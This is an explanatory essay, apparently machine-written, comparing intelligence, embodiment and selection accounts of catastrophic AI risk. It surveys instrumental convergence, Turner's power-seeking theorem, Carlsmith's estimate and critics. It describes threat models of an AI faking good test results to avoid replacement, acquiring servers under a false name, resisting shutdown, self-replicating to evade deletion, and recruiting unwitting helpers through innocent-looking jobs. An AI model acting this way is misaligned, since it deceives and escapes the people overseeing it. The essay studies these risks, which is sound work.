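# Does catastrophic risk from machines depend on intelligence, embodiment or evolutionary competition?

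## What are the three accounts, and what would it mean for risk to depend on one property?

People who expect machines to cause a catastrophe disagree about what would make a machine dangerous. On the intelligence account, the danger comes from a system that reasons and plans much better than people do, and so could get its way against their wishes. On the embodiment account, it comes from machines that can act physically, through weapons, robots, laboratories or factories. On the selection account, it comes from competition, which spreads the systems that persist and multiply best, whatever their makers want.

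The disagreement matters in practice because public bodies have to choose which risks to monitor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that regulators and safety institutes have limited resources and already divide them differently among several kinds of risk. The Korea AI Safety Institute counts loss of control as part of its job, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Governments also have to decide how long to wait for evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

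Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society, with human extinction as the extreme case. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, the philosophers Vold and Harris (2021) sort such harms by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). Existential risks, the worst on both counts, threaten nearly all future generations with death or a permanent and drastic fall in their quality of life. A global catastrophe that isn't existential affects fewer people or harms them less severely. Nuclear war, for example, could kill on an unprecedented scale, but experts think it fairly unlikely to cause human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining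 control", which could happen without any deaths.

### The three accounts

On the intelligence account, the main driver of risk is how capable a machine is at reasoning, planning and acquiring skills. Intelligence in this sense does not imply an inner life. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines it wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar state of mind. The highest level of intelligence is usually called superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.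 Ranking machines by intelligence assumes that one measure can compare very different systems, which Chalmers adopts as a simplification while granting that critics might question it.

In one hypothetical case, a company puts an AI system in charge of a long research project and gives it access to email, a budget and rented computers. The staff plan to replace it in a month. While planning, the system works out that replacement would end the project. From then on it performs flawlessly in every test, rents extra servers under another name and hires contractors for small jobs whose purpose they never learn. At each step it predicts what its overseers will check. By the time they notice, it runs services they cannot do without. The system has no robot or weapon, and people do all the physical work.

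On the embodiment account, risk depends on a machine's own power to act physically. Suppose a state fields several hundred thousand armed drones and ground robots that choose targets by simple rules. A false signal, or an order from an officer staging a coup, sends them into the cities. None of these machines can plan a week ahead or hold a conversation, but they kill because they are armed, numerous and faster to react than people. Few writers defend this account in a pure form. It appears mostly as an objection to the intelligence account ("without a body it cannot hurt us") and as a threat model for robots and weapons.

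Embodiment comes in degrees. In the strongest form, a machine directly drives its own actuators, such as motors, arms or weapons. In a weaker form, it sends commands over a network to equipment that belongs to someone else, such as a valve in a chemical plant or an automated laboratory. In the weakest form, it gets people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. A system can also be very good at something and have none of these abilities. Vold and Harris say that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, lacks "sufficient capacities for real-world modification". If influence through people counts as a body, then every chatbot with users has one, and the claim that machines need a body to do harm becomes nearly empty. The claim is interesting only if "body" means something closer to the strongest form.

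The selection account is about populations. Suppose a program copies itself onto badly protected servers, with small differences between copies. Administrators delete most of them. The next round descends from the copies they miss, which happen to hide better, copy faster or sit on computers that nobody dares to switch off. After a thousand rounds, the network is full of programs that are very hard to remove and use computing power that hospitals and power grids need, even though no one programmed them to do this and no single copy has a plan.

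Natural selection has a precise meaning, for which the standard reference is the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. He reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

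Under these conditions, any entities that vary, reproduce and inherit may evolve, even if they have no genes and aren't alive. The question can therefore arise for software, and some researchers write of evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Lewontin points out that it occurs between two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth if one divides faster. He also describes experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on bare RNA molecules, which have no intelligence, in a solution containing a copying enzyme and raw ingredients. Copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a chemical that slows RNA synthesis, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0. At those rates, starting from equal numbers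 and with ingredients that never ran out, the variant would outnumber the original by roughly 40,000 to one within an hour.

The three conditions work better as a test than as a law, because philosophers have found exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry describes some populations that evolve without meeting the conditions, and others that meet them but do not evolve, because selection holds a mixture of types in balance. Individuals must also leave more copies *because of* their traits, so a program that spreads by luck has not undergone selection.

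In a second form of the selection account, the competitors are firms and states rather than machines. A company that hands more of its decisions to AI cuts its costs and takes customers from its cautious rivals, who must then copy it or close. The practice of relying on AI can spread this way even if the machines are perfectly obedient. The two forms require different evidence, and an argument for one gives little support to the other.

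### What "depends on" can mean

The claim that risk depends on some property can mean several things. Here X stands for the property, such as high capability or having a body, and C stands for a catastrophe that the machine causes.

- X is *necessary* if C never happens without it: P(C | not X) = 0.
- X is *sufficient* if C follows whenever X is present: P(C | X) = 1.
- X is *aggravating* if it raises the probability of C: P(C | X) > P(C | not X).

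Each of these claims depends on different evidence. "Without a body it cannot hurt us" is a claim of necessity, so one credible way for a bodiless machine to cause mass death would refute it. That would not refute the weaker claim that bodies make matters worse. A single harmless machine with the property would refute a claim of sufficiency, so careful writers qualify such claims. Chalmers, arguing that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, adds "absent defeaters" to every step. He uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or active prevention.

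Vold and Harris reconstruct the best-known argument for the intelligence account, which concludes that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. This is a weaker claim than saying that intelligence is necessary for catastrophic risk, or that it is sufficient. Someone could accept it and still think that most highly capable machines would be harmless, or that quite stupid ones could be lethal.

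A property can also be necessary for catastrophe without being what risk mainly depends on. Every machine catastrophe would need a source of power, but nobody proposes that AI risk depends mainly on electricity. When people say that risk depends *mainly* on one property, they usually mean that, of the things that differ between machines and that somebody could change, this one changes the probability of catastrophe most. Sometimes no single property can be picked out this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 1% for a machine with neither high intelligence nor access to physical equipment, still 1% for a machine with only one of them, and 20% for a machine with both. Each property then adds 19 percentage points if the other is present and nothing if it is absent, so the increase can't be attributed to one more than the other.

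Existential catastrophes have no precedent, so, as Vold and Harris observe, estimates of their likelihood are subjective and the standard methods of risk analysis are hard to apply. The two authors decline to give probabilities and assess the arguments instead.

### Motive, means and persistence

Arguments about catastrophic risk can be assessed by whether they describe a complete path to the harm. A threat model is a description of such a path. It must specify what acts, what motive or pressure pushes it towards harm, what means it has to do the harm, and why attempts to intervene don't stop it. Without all of these, the path is incomplete. A machine that could poison a city but has nothing pushing it to do so is a hazard in the same sense as a chemical plant. If it is pushed to do so but can be unplugged in the first minute, the result is an incident rather than a catastrophe.

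"Motive" here includes more than malice. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the idea of a "robot rebellion" as science fiction. It argued that the danger comes from indifference, because people need scarce resources to survive and AIs might have other uses for them. The motive can also come entirely from outside the machine, as when a murderer uses an obedient weapon. Vold and Harris distinguish accidents, in which a system behaves in ways that nobody intended, from misuse, in which a person supplies the bad intention, and from structural risks, in which the technology changes the political or military environment in ways that increase danger.

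Researchers who study loss of control already use a similar division. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* separates what a system can do to undermine control (its capabilities) from how often and why it does so (its propensities). It recommends tracking precursor capabilities, including shutdown resistance and autonomous replication (a system making working copies of itself on other computers without human help). Both are relevant to persistence.

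How long machines must keep working in a threat model depends on the harm. A swarm of drones that kills a million people in an afternoon needs to operate only for that afternoon, but a lasting loss of human control over society requires machines that keep working for years. At some point, that raises the question of whether the machines could be self-sufficient, maintaining their own supply of power and chips and doing their own repairs without human labour.

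The accounts differ in which of these elements they claim to explain.

| Account | Motive or pressure | Means | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Yes: most goals make resources and continued operation useful (instrumental convergence) | Yes: planning, persuasion, hacking, invention | Yes: the machine foresees and evades attempts to stop it |
| Embodiment | No: it comes from a user, an enemy or a fault | Yes: weapons, robots, laboratories, factories | In part: machines can resist by force but need fuel and repair |
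| Selection among machines | Yes: variants that take resources and spread become common | No: whatever abilities the survivors happen to have | Yes: variants that are easy to remove disappear |
| Selection among firms and states | Yes: competitors that hold back lose ground | No: whatever machines the competitors deploy | Yes: none of them can afford to stop alone |

A "yes" records a claim, which may be false. A "no" shows where a defender has to rely on another account, which is not a defect in itself. For example, someone who fears armed robots has to explain who or what would turn them on people, and someone who fears evolving programs has to explain what the programs could do that would be catastrophic.

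### Where the ideas come from

The selection account is the oldest. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became a well-known novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than any animal. He thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. In his view, people breed their own successors by keeping and improving the machines that serve them. He expected humans to end up roughly where horses and dogs are now. He thought machines would treat them well on the whole, because machines would still depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them, though he allowed that machines might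 one day develop reproductive organs of their own. He still called for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this.

The word "robot" entered the language through the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers by the million, on the principle that the best worker is the cheapest one. Its customers also use them as soldiers. A scientist secretly makes a few hundred of them more human, and these lead a revolt in which the robots, who far outnumber people, kill everyone except one builder. The robots win by physical means, through their bodies, weapons and numbers, and their motive comes from the scientist's changes. They cannot persist, because the formula for making them is lost and their bodies will wear out without being replaced. Čapek was not much concerned with forecasting,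 and said in a reply to his critics, quoted on Seton Hill University's page about *R.U.R.*, that men interested him much more than robots did.

Alan Turing brought the argument back to thinking. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he described how machines might learn and improve. In a passage highlighted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing thought it probable that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which grew out of the 1863 letter.

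Turing left the mechanism vague, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good supplied one. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Bostrom).

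## Why would greater intelligence make a machine dangerous?

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion explains how a machine might come to outthink people, but not why it would harm them. The best-known argument for expecting harm combines two claims about goals. First, an extremely intelligent machine could have any goal at all. Second, whatever its goal, it would usually be better able to achieve it by staying in operation and gathering resources, which could bring it into conflict with people.

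### Any goal, similar means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Under this thesis, a machine could plan brilliantly and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

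Bostrom argues that a machine could be very intelligent and still keep a pointless aim, such as counting sand, or one that involves hurting people. His argument starts from the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and moral truths do motivate everyone who fully grasps them. A machine might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp those truths, or it might have another desire strong enough to override them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. More intelligence would not lead it to see that it ought to try to win.

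According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine can be highly intelligent without being decent, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is. Carlsmith points out that high intelligence and particular goals might tend to go together in practice. Bostrom also grants that people could predict a machine's goal if its designers knew how to give it one.

The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and improve themselves. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom built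 on this work but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because the trouble caused by not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

In many situations, a machine whose final goal lies some way in the future can do more to achieve it if it is still running later. It then has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own existence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses to explain why even a system with a trivial goal might pursue survival.

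A machine could have a similar reason to protect its goal. If people change a coffee-fetching machine's goal to making tea, it will fetch less coffee, so preventing the change serves its present goal. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal could matter more to software than survival does, because a duplicate with that goal could continue the work after the original is gone. In some cases, he adds, an agent might do better by changing its own goals, for example if others will only deal with a partner that visibly values keeping its word.

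A machine could come into conflict with people over resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted at length in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. People are physical resources and might also be threats.

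A machine with a motive to fight people might still lose, so the argument also needs a premise about power. In Vold and Harris's reconstruction, the premise is that people could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence, including human intelligence.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They compare the conflict to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. An amateur can be sure he will lose, but he can't predict which moves will beat him, because if he could, he would be as good as the program. On this view, it is a mistake to demand an account of exactly how a superintelligence would win. The losing side may not even know which methods exist, as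 the Aztecs did not know about guns before the Spanish arrived.

The chess analogy shows that an outcome can be predictable when the moves are not, but it doesn't show how large an advantage in intelligence a machine would need to defeat people. In chess, both sides start with equal forces, all the pieces are in view, and only the choice of moves matters. A real conflict could start with people holding nearly all the factories, armies and power stations, and a strong enough starting position outweighs greater skill. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will lose to many club players.

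### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the reasoning into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

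| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
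| 4. Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022, a year after he published the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith most doubted the two premises he put at 40%. On the third premise, he thought developers might make a lot of progress by training against power-seeking whenever they observed it, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems before release. A system could pass those tests by pretending to be safer than it is, but he thought this was fairly specific behaviour that only some systems would have an incentive for. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas,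 is very far from the end of human control.

He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. People who split an argument into many steps may understate the total because they hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so he treated the product as a lower bound. On the other hand, most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it, and he suspected that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. Small changes to the probabilities also add up. If the third and fifth premises were each at 57% and the rest were unchanged, the product would be just over 10%.

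The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the danger comes from capability alone. If the first premise were certain, the product would be 5.1% divided by 0.65, or about 8%. So on Carlsmith's original figures, even if very capable machines that can plan and are strategically aware arrived, there would be roughly a 92% chance that this particular catastrophe would not happen by 2070. Carlsmith takes the argument seriously, but his estimate still implies that high capability is far from sufficient for catastrophe. Most of the uncertainty concerns what goals the machines would have and how people would respond.

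### A theorem about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove mathematically a version of the claim that most goals favour survival. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of moving to each state after an action. A reward function assigns every state a number, its reward, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so as to collect as much reward as possible.

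In a toy case, an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with three exits, and the agent can go through any of them and remain there for good. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only the final state matters. If the rewards for the four final states are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are reached through the corridor, so avoiding shutdown is best three times in four. With 99 exits, it would be best 99 times in 100.

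Turner and colleagues define "most" by reshuffling rewards among states, so their theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and staying on is best in the other 18. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whichever reward function one starts from, at least as many reshufflings favour the action as favour the alternative. They prove that this holds when the final states the action leads to include a copy of those the alternative leads to, under certain conditions on how the states connect. The proof allows for a tie, and the size of any margin depends on the case.

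They also give power a formal definition. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward of the state itself, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do, on average, if we did not know its goal. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can either remain or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

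The result applies to some familiar environments, such as the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost kills the player early on, the only state left is the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must act optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that most real tasks involve hidden information. The agent must also give weight to long-term rewards. With γ at 0, the agent in the toy case would compare only the corridor with the shutdown state, and the odds of its avoiding shutdown would fall to even. Shutdown must be a single state, even if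 the rest of the world could vary afterwards. Finally, every reshuffling of the rewards counts equally, although, as Turner and colleagues note, designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The theorem also does not prove that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

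### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom wrote that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Gallow and Thorstad, both philosophers, reject that inference. Gallow says being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

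Thorstad says that a defender of the argument for catastrophe also has to show that a wide range of machines would seek permanent control over humanity. Many people want some power, but few would do serious harm to get a lot of it, and hardly anyone seeks that kind of control. A machine that values its own continued operation a little and human life a great deal would satisfy Bostrom's thesis without being a threat.

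Thorstad thinks the theorem doesn't close this gap. A result about shutdown would help to explain why people couldn't simply turn off a machine that was already trying to take over, but this assumes the machine has that motive, which is what had to be proved. Power in the formal sense doesn't help either, because it means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those could include saving whales or benefiting humanity.

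He also asks what happens if designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the toy case has nine of these states behind the shutdown door, nine of the twelve final states are harmless, so by the same counting, entering Dreamland is the agent's best choice in three cases out of four. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the threat has an easy fix. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally because they are so similar. But then the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, which undermines the original result too.

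This is a serious objection to the counting method, since the answer depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It is a weaker objection to the informal argument, which doesn't require counting states. Russell's machine stays on because it can't fetch coffee otherwise. The argument relies on the causal claim that most goals people would bother to give a machine concern things it can influence more while it is running.

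Gallow tests the thesis with a different model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires as a function that gives a number to each way the world could turn out. He draws this function at random and asks which choices it would make rational. His standard is generous to Bostrom, because he counts an option as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random. With four options, a 26% chance is enough. Even so, he finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that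 existential catastrophe is the default outcome.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Both Gallow's model and the theorem treat an AI's goals as random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which also draws goals at random, explains that the randomness represents ignorance about an agent's goals. How far these results apply to real machines therefore depends on how much people will know about the goals of the systems they build.

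Thorstad thinks that more intelligent machines will know enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He accepts that training can go wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, and he argues that language models understand human instructions too well to make similar mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

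That exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can state the right answer, which any system clever enough to be dangerous could also do. If orthogonality is true, a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Thorstad's stronger point is that, although mild failures of training are common, the burden is on defenders of the argument to explain why these would grow into a disregard for human life.

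### Does a drive to dominate need evolution?

A different objection, made by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), is that the whole argument projects human nature onto machines. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say it does not supply the goal. They argue that people link intelligence with dominance because both mattered in the social lives of our primate ancestors. Animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

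Zador and LeCun also offer evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Among orangutans, too, it is the males who compete. They think this suggests that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that no law forces intelligent agents to "turn into ruthless conquistadors", and he cites women as a highly advanced form of intelligence without that defect.

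The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who quotes Pinker in an essay for Human Progress, adds the example of a chess program. The program has the goal of winning in a loose sense, and it can't win while it is off, yet no chess program has ever resisted being unplugged just before it could deliver checkmate. Its goal covers one game, or even one move. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have lasting drives that apply in every situation and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, while the goals that programmers give to machines are narrow and depend on context.

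Defenders of instrumental convergence can agree with much of this. Bostrom says explicitly that a machine might place no value on its own survival, and Omohundro's drives are means to a machine's goals. A person can lock a shop door at night without any instinct for locking doors, and a machine without a survival instinct could likewise have a reason to avoid shutdown. The argument can start from Zador and LeCun's own definition of intelligence as skill in pursuing a goal. The examples of elephants and women are evidence against an innate link between intelligence and dominance, but the argument doesn't assume such a link.

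The chess program doesn't count against the argument either. Its model of the world contains only a board and 32 pieces, so it has no representation of a plug and no move that would protect one. Carlsmith restricts his argument to systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power. A chess program, however strong, fails the second condition. Both sides would therefore predict that it won't resist being switched off.

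They disagree about future systems that do understand their situation. Boudry thinks that these need not have lasting goals either, and that developers should give them goals of the form "do this only while you are running, and subject to further instructions". Developers could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. A machine with these goals would have no reason to resist shutdown, but developers don't write the goals of systems that learn. Carlsmith says that with current methods, developers search for a system that behaves well on some measure, and neither control nor fully understand the objectives it ends up with. Penalties can also misfire. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, negative feedback for seeking power could inadvertently reward a system for seeking it discreetly, or in situations that nobody monitors closely.

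So the objection refutes the idea that intelligence alone brings ambition. A machine would resist shutdown or not depending on whether its goals extend beyond its current task, and companies have a commercial reason to build machines with such goals. A company that wants an AI system to run a year-long project needs it to keep pursuing the same aim through obstacles and interruptions. Boudry himself makes an exception for machines that undergo natural selection without human supervision, which he thinks could acquire a robust drive for self-preservation.

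### How much power does intelligence buy?

A machine with a motive to take control would still need to be able to do it. The usual argument that intelligence would be enough rests on a comparison between species. Chimpanzees are strong, but their fate depends on humans, apparently because humans are more intelligent.

Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A single human without tools or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes from groups of people who build on the knowledge and technology of earlier generations, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the individual brain. This weakens the inference from greater intelligence to control. But it doesn't show that machines would be safe, because they could also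 form groups and could start from the knowledge that people have already written down.

Intelligence itself may also have limits. Vold and Harris discuss Chalmers's suggestion that each improvement a machine makes to itself might take more effort than it is worth, because improvements in intelligence have diminishing returns. They also report speculation by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that every form of intelligence faces a "wall-of-complexity" because the difficulty of problems grows exponentially. He thought this might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours aren't more intelligent than us. These are reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion would last long, but they don't show that it would stop near the human level.

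Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise another objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people already use technology, including AI, to increase their own power. They also doubt that many tasks are like chess, where a better thinker can far outperform everyone else. Much of the error in predicting elections, for instance, comes from chance, which no amount of thought can remove. They expect that AI won't be meaningfully better at such forecasting than well-trained teams of people with simple tools. Some knowledge also comes only from trying things out in the world, which takes time and can be too risky to rush.

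Slow experiments limit how much a faster thinker can speed up a project. Suppose a team needs one year of thinking and five years of trials to develop a drug. A machine that thinks a million times faster would cut the year to about half a minute, but the project would still take five years. The speed-up is large only where thinking takes up most of the time, as in mathematics and much of programming. A machine that also thinks better could save more time by choosing trials that are more likely to work, and the two sides disagree partly about how much time this could save.

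But machines have advantages that don't depend on deeper insight. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, compares brains with computer hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals travel through nerves at hundreds of metres a second and through optical cable about a million times faster. These ratios don't translate directly into speed of thought, since a computer may need many cycles to do what a neuron does in one. Computers can also fill warehouses and don't tire, and people can copy software far more easily than they can train a new expert.

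In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, based his argument largely on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, and he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, people would face something like the population of a large country, able to work around the clock and coordinate.

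This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Diminishing returns to intelligence matter less if the advantage comes from numbers. A large enough workforce can run many experiments at once, although each takes as long as before and somebody has to provide the laboratories. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require a machine more intelligent than a capable person. If his estimate is even roughly right, a system could become dangerous well before it was superintelligent, and the danger would depend as much on how many copies the available hardware could run as on how well each copy could think.

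## Does a machine need a body to cause a catastrophe?

The several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's estimate could do anything people do at a keyboard, but they couldn't physically pull a trigger, run an experiment or replace a failed transformer at a power station. Every path to mass death includes some physical act, and until robots are good enough to perform it, a person has to, and that person could refuse. The software would also need people afterwards to keep its computers running. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post that collects answers to this objection, describes one version of it, that an AI would probably not turn against humanity while it depends on people for its servers and power.

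The objection contains two claims, one about whether a machine without a body could cause a catastrophe and the other about whether it could keep running afterwards. They need separate answers because a machine could help to kill a great many people even if it stopped working a week later.

### Acting through people

The shortest reply in *Memetic Judo #2* is that a dictator couldn't invade a country on his own either. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI could pay, trick or blackmail people, or ask them for help. In one real case the page gives, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, without trying to. In another, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o,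 a model that tended to flatter its users, and many of them demanded it back.

These cases show that text on a screen can get people to act, but they are weaker evidence that it can get people to do things that require sacrifice, break the law or plainly cause harm. People obey a dictator largely because they expect everyone else to obey, and because his police punish those who don't. A crime boss in prison gives orders to associates who knew and feared him before his arrest. A new machine would have no such organisation, so it would have to build one or use one that people had already put under its control.

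A machine would have an advantage in recruiting because it could approach far more people than any human organiser. If, to use invented figures, one person in 10,000 would do something seriously illegal for a stranger online, a machine that contacted a million people would find 100 helpers. But if one person in 1,000 reported the approach to the police, there would also be 1,000 reports. Helpers who don't know what they are working on would therefore be more useful than willing accomplices, and *Memetic Judo #2* suggests remote workers and outsourcing companies. This would still work only if the project could be divided into innocent-looking jobs and nobody saw enough of them together to raise the alarm.

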